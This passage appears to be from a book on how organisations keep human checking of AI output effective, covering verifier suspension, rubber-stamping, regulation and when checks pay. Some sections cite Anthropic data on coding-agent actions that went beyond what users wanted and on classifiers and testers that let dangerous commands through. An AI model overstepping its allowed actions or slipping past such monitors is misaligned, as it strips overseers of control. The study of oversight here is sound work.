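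Exam boards can stop examiners from marking because they plan for it. According to *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), they estimate at least six months ahead how many examiners they will need, and generally recruit extra people in case some drop out or have to be stopped. By contrast, TSA didn't have enough screeners at 11 of the 15 busiest US airports in 2004, so dismissing people would have made the shortage worse.

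Some pharmacies in Britain and several US states also permit specially trained technicians to make the final check on medicines that another technician has prepared. The checker confirms that the package contains the right medicine, strength and quantity, while a pharmacist remains responsible for deciding whether the prescription suits the patient. A technician who loses this permission can go back to preparing medicines, so withdrawing it is less drastic.

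A clinic could divide the checking of AI-drafted replies in a similar way. An administrator might check names, dates and phone numbers, while a doctor checks the medical advice. The clinic could then withdraw either permission without affecting the other.

### Losing permission to check AI output

There is no well-known licence specifically for checking AI output. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But each organisation chooses those people itself, and the Act doesn't create a public register from which a regulator could remove them.

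Permission to verify AI output is usually an internal authorisation, which an employer can withdraw by changing the reviewer's software access. This is quick but may give the reviewer little protection. The withdrawal does not apply at other companies, so a reviewer who loses permission at one can start the same work at another the next day.

Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals can also lose the right to practice. In November 2023, Colorado suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day after he filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had not checked them, and when the judge raised concerns, he wrongly blamed a legal intern. He had to serve 90 days of the suspension and could avoid the rest by completing two years of probation.

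Crabill was punished for conduct, not for failing a test. The false explanation to the judge also counted against Crabill, so the case doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would receive just for failing to check. Professional discipline can deter people from signing work they haven't read. But it usually starts with a complaint or a noticed error, so it will rarely identify a conscientious verifier whose catch rate has slipped from 90% to 75%.

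### Deciding when to suspend someone

The three older trades make different choices about what starts the process and what happens next.

| | Cervical smears | US airport screening | English exam marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A score below 90% on an annual test | One failed covert test, a failed part of the annual review, or a low score on planted images | Marks too far from the agreed ones on planted answers |
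| What happens first | A retest, with no limit on work | After a covert test, no work in that function until retrained | A pause or stop |
| What the person needs to return | After a third failure, 35 hours of education and a new pass | Remedial training | Retraining and a check |
| Whether the person can do other work | The rule covers smears only | Yes, in functions not affected | Yes, on other questions |

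An employer can act on weaker evidence when the consequence for the checker is small. One bad month might justify planting more errors in the output the person checks or having a colleague re-check some of their work, but suspension should wait for a second result that confirms the decline, since the first may be due to chance.

For a clinic whose doctors check AI-drafted replies, the process might look like this:

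1. A doctor's control chart signals a decline. The clinic plants a second set of errors over the next two weeks, and a colleague re-checks the doctor's approvals of the kind of reply that caused the misses.
2. If the second set confirms the decline, the doctor stops approving that kind of reply alone and receives training on it. A colleague rereads some of the doctor's earlier approvals.
3. The doctor takes a new test and has to meet separate limits for misses and false alarms. After passing, the doctor returns to full duties, but a colleague re-checks a sample of approvals for the first month.
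4. If the doctor fails twice, the clinic withdraws permission for that kind of reply but not necessarily for others.

The clinic should be able to skip the first stage if the miss was very dangerous or the doctor never opened the reply. Either one is direct evidence of a serious problem, so the clinic isn't relying on an error rate estimated from a small sample.

A doctor in the second stage can continue working if a colleague checks every verdict, as in the third stage of the cytology ladder. This may be safer than normal service. If the doctor catches 75% of errors and the colleague catches 90% of those that remain, together they stop 97.5%. The true figure will probably be lower because both may struggle with the same errors. Few employers could keep this up for long, because it takes two people's time on every reply.

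### What to retrain

Retraining can concentrate on the errors a person missed or cover the whole job. The cytology rule does both, requiring training "in the area of failure" after the second test and at least 35 hours of training after the third. An inspector can easily check the hours, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone has learned.

Targeted training depends on telling people what they got wrong. The College of American Pathologists recommends telling people who take the smear test which slides they missed, how they answered and what the agreed answer was. But TSA's reason for withholding results was understandable, because a verifier who sees the exact test items may remember them, and employers have a limited number of good items.

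A clinic can teach a doctor what to look for without having to throw away its test. It could tell the doctor, "You missed three drafts that left out urgent warning signs", use other drafts with the same fault for practice, and then test the doctor on a third set.

Before booking a course, the clinic should check whether fatigue or unfamiliarity with a new rule caused the problem. Training won't help a tired doctor, and five minutes may be enough to explain a new rule.

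### Reviewing past verdicts

Suspending a verifier stops them from missing more errors, but wrong outputs they approved may already have reached people. The employer therefore has to decide whether to review the verifier's earlier approvals, and how far back to go.

The cytology ladder requires surprisingly little of this. A colleague re-examines only the slides that a person reads after hearing about the second failure. Someone who reads 100 slides a day, the legal maximum, could read about 3,000 in the 45 days before the retest, and the rule doesn't require anyone to look at those again. (A separate rule protects some patients. When a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer, it must review the patient's normal slides from the previous five years.)

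In 1990, the government proposed a far more demanding version, which required re-examining 500 slides for anyone who failed a first test. It dropped the idea after laboratories and staff objected. For the 1,177 people who failed a first test in 2005, this would have meant re-examining 588,500 slides, or nearly 5,900 days of work at the legal maximum daily rate. Many of them may have failed through bad luck, so much of that effort would have gone into checking competent work.

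Suppose a doctor approves or corrects 150 AI drafts a day, of which 1% are wrong, and the doctor's catch rate falls from 90% to 75%. If the clinic notices 20 working days later, the doctor will have seen 3,000 drafts in that time, 30 of them wrong, and missed seven or eight of those instead of the three expected at the old rate. At 36 seconds a draft, a colleague would need about 30 hours to reread all 3,000, or roughly four hours for each miss.

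Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the doctor was missing. It is reasonable to spend four hours to find a patient with signs of a blood clot, but not to find a wrong fax number. If all the planted errors that the doctor missed concerned chest pain, and 5% of messages mention it, the colleague can reread just those 150 replies in an hour and a half. The colleague should start with the most recent ones, because there may still be time to help those patients.

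The clinic also needs to estimate when the decline began. On a cumulative sum chart, a reasonable guess is the last time the total stood at zero. With few planted errors, that guess could be weeks out, so it makes sense for the colleague to start checking from that date and go further back if they find many misses soon after it.

### Conditions for return

Before lifting a suspension, an employer needs evidence of improvement, not just a completed course. People who fail the smear test must pass it again, but CMS lets them retake it indefinitely. Someone who is right on 80% of slides has about a 21% chance of passing a 20-slide test. Even if training taught them nothing, they would have a 68% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

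A limit on attempts would prevent this, but it would also turn away a few people who had improved but were unlucky. A longer test is fairer. It costs more, but few verifiers are suspended, and the employer already has reason to doubt those who are.

The manager who has to fill tomorrow's shifts should not decide whether a checker is retrained, suspended or loses permission to verify. TSA's 2009 policy, *TSO Training Requirements for Retention*, lets local security directors reassign, retain or dismiss screeners who fail initial certification or training for a new function or machine. The directors must take workload and "operational needs" into account. This makes sense when they are deciding whether to move a baggage screener to a passenger checkpoint. But if the same considerations influence whether someone passes, a busy airport will end up with lower standards than a quiet one.

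### Appeals

Even a long test can be unfair if the answer key is wrong. For smear tests, three pathologists must agree on the diagnosis before a slide can be used in a test. But in a US study, four computer-based slides that had met this standard were so ambiguous that fewer than 90% of the people tested agreed with the official answer. People who lost points on those slides may not have made a mistake.

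The College of American Pathologists lets anyone who scores below 90% appeal. At least three referees look at the disputed slide again. If one of them disagrees with the official answer, the person wins the appeal and the College removes the slide from future tests. This is generous to the person, but it is consistent with the requirement that experts agree unanimously on a slide before it is used.

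An appeals process is useful only if people know about it. In 2005, some people who took the national smear test didn't know they could appeal, because the provider described the process only to those who asked. An employer of AI verifiers should explain the appeals process before testing anyone, and should let a suspended person see the AI's output, their own verdict and the official answer. Showing them these will use up some test items, but few compared with the number that everyone else takes. If the official answer is wrong, the employer also has to correct the scores of other verifiers who saw the same item, including those who never complained.

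Verifiers may want to challenge the test itself as well as the answer key. A doctor could argue that the clinic planted mostly unusual errors, or that colleagues had more time. The appeal should therefore go to someone who can examine how the clinic ran the test, and the doctor shouldn't have to prove that every answer was correct.

### Whether withdrawing permission makes checking safer

The best argument for suspending people is that retraining takes time, and others are at risk until it is finished. A doctor's course next month doesn't help a patient who receives a dangerous reply before then. The possibility of suspension may also persuade people to practise, and it gives an employer a way to act when advice and training haven't worked.

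Many pathologists wanted the government to test whole laboratories, because diagnosis is a team effort. CMS replied that individual tests in Maryland had revealed high failure rates among certain people and groups, including pathologists without a cytotechnologist, and that laboratory averages would probably have hidden those rates. This is a good reason to test individuals, but a high failure rate doesn't prove that the individuals are at fault. Pathologists with a cytotechnologist can choose to take the test on slides where someone has already marked the suspicious cells. Giving the others the same help at work might do more good than suspending them.

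Suspending a verifier can also make colleagues less accurate by adding to their work. Suppose three doctors each check 150 AI drafts a day, and 1% of the drafts are wrong. Two of the doctors catch 90% of errors and the third catches 75%, so together they miss 0.675 errors a day. If the clinic suspends the third doctor, the other two have to check 225 drafts each. If the extra work lowers their catch rate to 85%, they still miss 0.675 errors a day between them. The clinic would have done better to have a trained replacement ready, as exam boards do, or to send fewer drafts for checking.

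Fear of suspension may also make people reject too much. A verifier can lose their job over a missed error, while a false alarm usually takes only a few minutes of somebody else's time. If worry raised the careful verifier's false-alarm rate in the first chapter's example from 2% to 10%, false alarms would rise from 198 to 990, and colleagues might start ignoring that person's rejections. An employer can discourage this by limiting false alarms as well as misses. It should also avoid suspending people for a single ordinary miss, since even a very good verifier will miss some errors.

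Suspending individual reviewers is least useful when nearly all of them fail the standard. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a company required its reviewers to stop 80% and got the same result, it would have to suspend almost all of them, and their replacements would probably do no better. The company would need to change the prompts, the workload or the system. Before suspending anyone, an employer should therefore check whether a typical colleague would have passed in the same conditions.

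## Recognising and preventing rubber-stamp approval

Retraining can help verifiers who look for errors and fail to find them, but it does little for those who approve outputs without looking, often because their job leaves them no time to check. Both groups miss errors, so an employer can't tell from a low catch rate alone which problem it has.

### What regulators ask for

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 14 covers their design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply systems that overseers can understand, override and stop. The systems must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since awareness is a weak protection. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

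The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months.

Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

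The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. Its *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, check that they have suitable qualifications, and log every override with the reason for it. It gives no figure for a manageable caseload. It asks for target accuracy rates for the AI's output but not for the reviewers.

The ICO is stricter about decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a benefit. Its draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts a decision as "solely automated" unless a person was meaningfully involved in it. That person must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checked remain solely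 automated. If staff rubber-stamp such decisions, the law therefore treats them as solely automated, and the organisation must give people extra safeguards, including a way to contest the result. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

None of these rules and guidelines requires an organisation to measure its verifiers' catch rate. The 2025 EDPS paper doesn't either, and it offers no legal interpretation, but it calls for standard ways to assess whether human involvement detects and corrects errors. This suggests that regulators had none to recommend. The ICO's advice comes closest to measurement with an optional exercise called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

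An employer could therefore have qualified staff, a reasonable caseload and a complete log, and still catch only one error in seven. A regulator might object, since Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". But the regulator would have to establish what that means without a numerical standard.

### 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected some claims. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked each treatment against a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. If it wasn't, the claim could go into a batch for one of the company's doctors, who could reject it on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

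Internal documents showed that doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director rejected roughly 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said "We literally click and submit" and put the speed at 50 claims in ten seconds.

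Cigna disputed the story, and its reply is quoted in the title of Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Cigna also said that the process let it pay claims quickly and left its doctors more time for complex reviews, according to an interview with one of the reporters on OPB, a public broadcaster. It added that a rejection should not cost patients extra if they had used a provider in Cigna's network. The reporter accepted that the system paid some claims quickly, but said the investigation was about the ones it didn't pay.

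Two customers sued in California, where the law requires insurers to review cases individually. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case raised the question of whether an algorithm can do that review or whether a person must.

The average of 1.2 seconds is very strong evidence that doctors did not weigh each case medically, but it doesn't show how many rejections were wrong. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, the rejection may be correct even if nobody has read the file. A congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported on, cited a group of denials, about 80% of which were overturned. But these were refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the letter applied the figures to other claims only with the caveat "if these figures are at all illustrative".

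The system allowed doctors to work like this, so replacing them would probably have changed little. The EDPS warns more generally against making the operator a scapegoat when the organisation has designed a job that nobody could do properly.

### Five warning signs and how each misleads

Few workplaces will have evidence as clear as Cigna's timings. An employer is more likely to see one of the signs below, each of which can have an innocent explanation. A reviewer who rubber-stamps can also avoid showing any of them.

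| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a rubber-stamper can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves nearly everything | Nearly everything is correct | Reject a few items at random |
| Spends very little time on each item | The items are short and familiar | Leave each item open for a while |
| Writes identical comments | The software fills them in, or the same fault keeps recurring | Have a chatbot write varied ones |
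| Never overrides the AI | Errors are rare, or a manager forbids overrides | Change some wording now and then |
| Approves planted errors | The planted errors are unusually subtle | Learn to recognise planted items |

**Approval rate.** A 99% approval rate is right if 99% of outputs are good. In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how independently the officers judged each case. As with the police tool in Durham, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often VioGén was right.

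Comparing approval rates for two kinds of output is more useful. Suppose a clinic knows from second reviews that 1% of routine drafts and 10% of drafts about medication changes are wrong. The careful verifier in the first chapter, who stops 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 2% of good ones, would approve 97.4% of the routine drafts and 92.2% of the medication drafts. Someone who approves everything, or who rejects items at random to look busy, would have the same approval rate for both.

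Whether a run of approvals without an override is suspicious depends on its length and on how rare errors are. On routine drafts, the careful verifier would approve 200 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who stops 60% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm would approve 1,000 commands in a row 55% of the time. The run would have to reach about 5,000 commands before that chance fell to 5%.

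Reviewers may also rarely override a system because their managers discourage it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors, a problem that training the advisers about automation bias would not have solved.

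**Time per item.** A very short time can show that someone didn't read the whole item. The 103-word draft about a sore elbow takes around 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so a doctor who approves it after three seconds can't have read it all. Long times are much less informative, because the doctor may have been on the phone, and people whose minds wander can take longer to decide that nothing is wrong. Averages can also hide very short times, since someone who averages 20 seconds may spend 38 on half the drafts and two on the rest.

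Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. The first could mean that the verifier has become better at the job, but the second is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping. If a doctor spends 12 seconds on every draft, whether it has 40 words or 200, they are probably not reading the long ones in full.

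Four hundred comments that all read "Reviewed, no issues" look like rubber-stamping, but they may be default text. Detailed comments don't prove that a review was good either. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer from an agent often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They could give a sensible account of what they had looked at, but they had not checked the answer.

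A comment is more convincing if it includes a fact that isn't in the AI's output, such as the date of the blood test that the verifier compared with the draft. Supervisors can check a few of these facts against the patient's record.

Missing one planted error is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful verifier who catches 60% of planted errors will miss three in a row about 6% of the time. To find out whether someone is looking at all, an employer needs to plant errors that almost any attentive person would notice, such as a reply addressed to the wrong patient. If attentive people catch 95% of these, they will miss two in a row only once in 400 times. Catching such obvious errors shows very little about someone's ability to find subtle ones, so employers should exclude them from the ordinary catch rate.

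Another useful record is whether the verifier opened the material that the check depends on. Nobody can tell from the draft alone whether a dose matches the patient's prescription. If a doctor approved 80 such drafts without opening any prescriptions, the doctor was rubber-stamping the doses, even if they knew a few of the patients well enough not to look. Opening a prescription doesn't prove that the doctor read it, though.

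The ICO has also avoided treating agreement alone as proof of rubber-stamping. In 2019, as reported by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), it advised flagging reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. A supervisor could test whether a verifier has assessed the output by asking, straight after a randomly chosen approval, what they had checked. Asking the next day would be unfair, because someone who has checked 150 drafts is unlikely to remember a particular one.

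This monitoring is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer may later use the data for purposes that staff never expected. It also stops working if people change their behaviour to satisfy it. When they learn that approvals under ten seconds get them into trouble, many will wait ten seconds and then click. Behavioural signs are therefore better for deciding whose work to re-check than whom to punish.

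### What the remedies cost and how to tell if they fail

Most proposed remedies for rubber-stamping are sensible, but there is little direct evidence about them from people who check AI output for a living. An employer that adopts one should therefore decide in advance what result would show that it didn't work.

| Remedy | Main cost | Result that would show it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily workload limit | More staff, or fewer items checked | Verifiers finish early and miss as many errors as before |
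| Breaks and rotation | Paid time away from checking; handovers | The catch rate is no higher after a break than before it |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Much of the time that the AI was meant to save | Verifiers drop correct first answers when the AI disagrees |
| Two independent verifiers | Twice the hours | The second verifier finds almost nothing that the first missed, while planted errors still get past both |
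| Fewer, better-chosen items | Some errors never reach a person | A random sample of unchecked items contains more errors than expected |
| Pay that doesn't reward speed alone | Fewer items per hour | Output falls but misses don't, or false alarms rise sharply |
| Real power to reject | Delays and some mistaken rejections | Verifiers approve outputs that they privately call wrong |

Chance can easily hide whether a remedy worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, an employer needs about 350 planted errors without the remedy and 350 with it. A team of 20 doctors who each see seven or eight planted errors a day would get through all 700 in about a week, but one doctor would need more than four months.

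### Workload limits

Cytology has the clearest limit. Under US rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours. Someone who works for four hours may examine at most 50, so the average is at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Under the rules, 100 is an absolute maximum, not a target, and each laboratory must set a personal limit for everyone who screens slides and reassess it at least every six months.

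Many laboratories now use machines that scan a slide and choose the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. One common system selects 22. US regulators count the work like this:

| What the person examines | Counts as |
|---|---|
| The whole slide | 1 slide |
| Only the areas that the machine selected | half a slide |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1½ slides |

Someone who examined only the selected areas could therefore review 200 slides a day. If a quarter of the slides also needed a full examination, each slide would count as three quarters of a slide on average, and the limit would be 133.

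The principle carries over well to AI output because the limit depends on how much a person has to look at, not just on the number of cases. If a clinic's software highlights the doses and warning signs in a draft message, a doctor who reads only those parts does less work than one who reads the whole message and the patient's record. But people may search less carefully outside the highlighted parts, as they did with the unmarked letters in Matzen and colleagues' experiment. The weights are also a regulator's convention, so the half-slide weight used in cytology may not be right for a highlighted message.

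Limiting how many items people check does not by itself make them look at each one. At the speed the former Cigna doctor described, 100 claims would take 20 seconds. The cytology rule addresses this by tying the number of slides to hours worked, although a person could still rush through the slides in the morning and do nothing in the afternoon.

Lowering the limit on how many drafts each doctor checks is expensive, because a clinic with 3,000 drafts a day needs 20 doctors if the daily maximum is 150 each and 30 if it is 100. The best evidence that a lower limit might be worthwhile comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which the catch rate was lower late in a session. However, the early and late figures came from different people, and both rates were very low.

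### Breaks and rotation

Laboratory research provides good support for breaks, since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after resting. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shifts, but they cite no trial showing that these improve people's checking of AI output. If staff take a ten-minute break every hour, an employer needs 20% more of them to check the same number of items. Breaks won't help verifiers who approve everything because their manager wants the queue cleared by the end of the day.

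Rotation can mean moving to another task or doing the same task without AI for a while. Working unaided also keeps skills in use and gives the employer a recent record of what each person can do alone. Rotation is most disruptive on long jobs. A developer who takes over supervising an agent halfway through a task has to find out what it has already done, and may miss an error that the previous supervisor would have recognised.

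Another argument for rotation is political. The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux for fixed terms in oversight roles, meant to keep auditors and review panels from growing too close to the organisation they check. Fixed terms would address divided loyalty but not fatigue, and they might remove people just as they had learned the job.

### Judging first

The EDPS suggests that people could record their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from this in their heart-sound experiment, so an employer can't count on it to help people catch more AI errors.

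Recording a doctor's answer before and after they see the AI's suggestion may help identify the cause of an error. If the first answer is right and the final one is wrong, the AI's suggestion is the likely cause. If both are wrong, the doctor may need training in the subject. Ordinary approval records can't separate these two problems.

Forming an answer before seeing the AI's takes extra time, and how much depends on the task. Classifying a heart sound twice adds a few seconds, but writing a full reply to a patient before seeing the AI's draft would make the draft pointless. A doctor could instead read the patient's message, note what any safe reply must contain, such as a question about chest pain, and then look for it in the draft. This would take less time and should make omissions easier to spot, but it needs testing.

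### Two verifiers

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the AI Act bars anyone from acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

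The EDPS distinguishes between checking in sequence, where the second person reviews the first one's decision, and checking in parallel, which amounts to a blind second review of every item. Parallel checking protects better against rubber-stamping. In sequence, the second person can simply copy the first one's decision, and each may take less care because they expect the other to be careful.

Two verifiers who each stop 60% of errors would together stop 84% if their misses were unrelated, but their misses are usually related. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, they would together stop only about 68 of the 100, so paying a second verifier would stop about eight more errors rather than 24.

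The employer also has to decide what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes that their errors are unrelated and that each wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs.

| Rule | Wrong outputs stopped | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 60% | 2% |
| Reject if either verifier rejects | 84% | about 4% |
| Reject only if both reject | 36% | 0.04% |

If two people check an output and both must agree to reject it, they will stop fewer errors than one person checking alone. A company could introduce this rule by accident, for example by asking a second person to confirm every rejection but no approvals. The AI Act's rule for biometric identification is safer because either of the two people can prevent action by refusing to confirm the match.

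### Fewer, better-chosen items

Checking only some of the work can be safer than checking all of it badly. In its automatic mode, Anthropic's coding agent reads files and takes other actions that can't change anything without a check. It also edits files inside the project folder without one, because the developer can review and undo those edits later. Only the remaining actions, such as commands that reach outside the project, go to an automated check. An employer could sort work for human verifiers in the same way.

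The gain depends on how accurately the filter sorts outputs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a filter selects 90 of the wrong ones along with 8% of the good ones. The verifier then has to check 882 outputs instead of 10,000, and about one in ten of those is wrong. A verifier who stopped 60 errors when checking everything now has to stop 60 of those 90, or 67%, to do as well as before. That seems achievable, because the verifier has over ten times as long for each output and errors are no longer rare, but it isn't guaranteed.

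The other ten errors go out without the verifier seeing them. Real filters may be worse than this one. When Anthropic tested an early version of its automated check on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been from 9% to 30%. An employer that uses a filter should therefore have someone read a random sample of the outputs it doesn't select. In the example above, about one in 900 of those outputs would be wrong, so finding five errors in a sample of 900 would be a strong sign that the filter was missing more than it should.

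The law may also limit the use of selective checks. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a benefits office whose staff checked only the doubtful refusals would have to treat the rest as automated decisions and provide the required safeguards. The EDPS adds that checking a sample afterwards comes too late for anyone already harmed and may miss errors that affect a small group of people.

### Pay, targets and the power to reject

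Paying reviewers a flat rate per item gives them a strong reason not to read it. Someone who spends five seconds on a draft would earn about seven times as much per hour as someone who spends 36. Targets can have the same effect on salaried staff. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal targets prioritised volume over accuracy.

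Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good oversight. They also advise against giving the job to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. Choosing what to reward is difficult. A bonus for every error found would encourage people to reject good work, and a bonus for catching planted errors would encourage them to hunt for those. An hourly wage with a minimum standard for both misses and false alarms is harder to exploit. No trial has compared these ways of paying people who check AI output, so the employer would have to run its own.

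Verifiers also need to be able to reject an output without suffering for it. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers should have the authority to override the AI and feel confident that they won't be penalised. A written policy is not enough, as the Polish advisers found. Some practical signs are easier to check, such as how often managers release an output that a verifier has rejected, whether people who reject more than average get worse shifts, and how many clicks each verdict takes.

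The ICO's advice to log every override with a reason could make rubber-stamping worse. If approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form, a busy person has a reason to approve. The log is still useful because it shows which faults recur. An employer can reduce the imbalance by offering a short list of reasons for overrides and by also asking for a reason after a random sample of approvals.

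Even people with full authority to reject an AI's recommendations may not use it as a regulator hopes. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. A bank that wants its staff to reject discriminatory recommendations therefore has to tell them so, and stand by that instruction even when it loses a profitable customer.

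## When to keep, redesign or replace a human check

Good pay, a reasonable workload and real power to reject outputs all help verifiers, but the check may still not be worth having. An employer can find out by comparing how well the AI alone, a person working unaided, and the person working with the AI do on the same outputs. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or the employer is paying for checking that adds nothing. They should also do no worse than the unaided person, or the AI is causing errors that people would not have made alone.

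| Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the unaided person? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep the check if the gain justifies the time |
| Yes | No | Redesign it so that people judge without the AI's suggestion |
| No | Yes | Automate routine cases and give people the ones where they beat the AI |
| No | No | Use whichever does better alone |

In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who used the AI failed the first test when the AI was accurate, and failed the second test after its accuracy fell. An employer therefore has to repeat the comparison when the AI changes.

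Human checks often fail the first test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so checks that once passed the first test may now fail it.

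The second test can be too strict when the AI saves a lot of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes calculating a break-even point instead. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to deal with later.

### What six commands are worth

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers and an automated check, the classifier, judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

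| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' six catches to the classifier's 937 raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The combination passes both tests, but it only narrowly passes the first, because the testers reduced the number of misses from 116 to 110. With so few cases, the true number of additional catches could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 13. People who knew that software had already approved a command might also check it less carefully than these testers did.

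Whether it is worth having people catch six more dangerous commands depends on how many harmless ones they must read to do it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,053 dangerous commands would appear among about 1,053,000. People reading all of them would stop six that the classifier had allowed, or one for every 175,500 commands read. At five seconds per command, that is about 244 hours of reading for each extra command stopped.

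| Dangerous commands | Commands per extra catch | Reading time per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 175,500 | 244 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 million | 2,400 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17.6 million | 24,000 hours |

A company might spend 244 hours to save a customer database that has no backup, but it wouldn't do so to save an afternoon's work. Anthropic doesn't report how severe the six commands were. If they included the worst of the 116, catching them would be worth much more than a 5% cut in misses suggests.

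People can catch dangerous commands in less time if they read only the commands that could do severe damage. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the commands that could do severe damage make up 1% of the total but include half of the dangerous ones. People would then need about five hours of reading to catch each additional dangerous command, instead of 244, even if they read no more carefully. Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems fits this calculation.

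The company could also spend the money on the classifier. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, a cut of about two fifths, compared with one twentieth from adding the testers. The two figures come from quite different tests, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than the agent's ordinary mistakes.

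### When checking stops paying

Lijo also derives the error rate below which a person should stop checking altogether. Suppose that finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. If a share *q* of outputs is wrong, the first minute of checking has a chance of about *q* / *κ* of finding an error, and each one found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute pays for itself only if:

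*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If checking for an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with it later takes 600, checking saves time when the error rate is above 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. This threshold can differ greatly between errors in the same output. Suppose a doctor needs one minute to check each detail in an AI-drafted reply and another minute to fix it if it is wrong. If a missed wrong phone number takes half an hour to deal with later, checking phone numbers saves time only when more than one in 29 is wrong. If the clinic treats a missed wrong dose as equivalent to losing 100 hours, checking doses is worthwhile when more than one in about 6,000 is wrong. Measuring harm to a patient in hours is a value judgement, and some clinics will reasonably refuse to do it.

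The formula assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error. If people can recognise only 60% of errors however long they look, the 0.85% threshold rises to 1.4%. Checking for errors that nobody can recognise is never worthwhile.

Before dropping a check, the employer needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.85% takes 352 outputs in a row without an error, assuming the people auditing them miss nothing. If the auditors catch 60% of errors, it takes about 590 outputs in a row with no error found. A new model may make different errors, so the count has to start again.

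### The case for automated review

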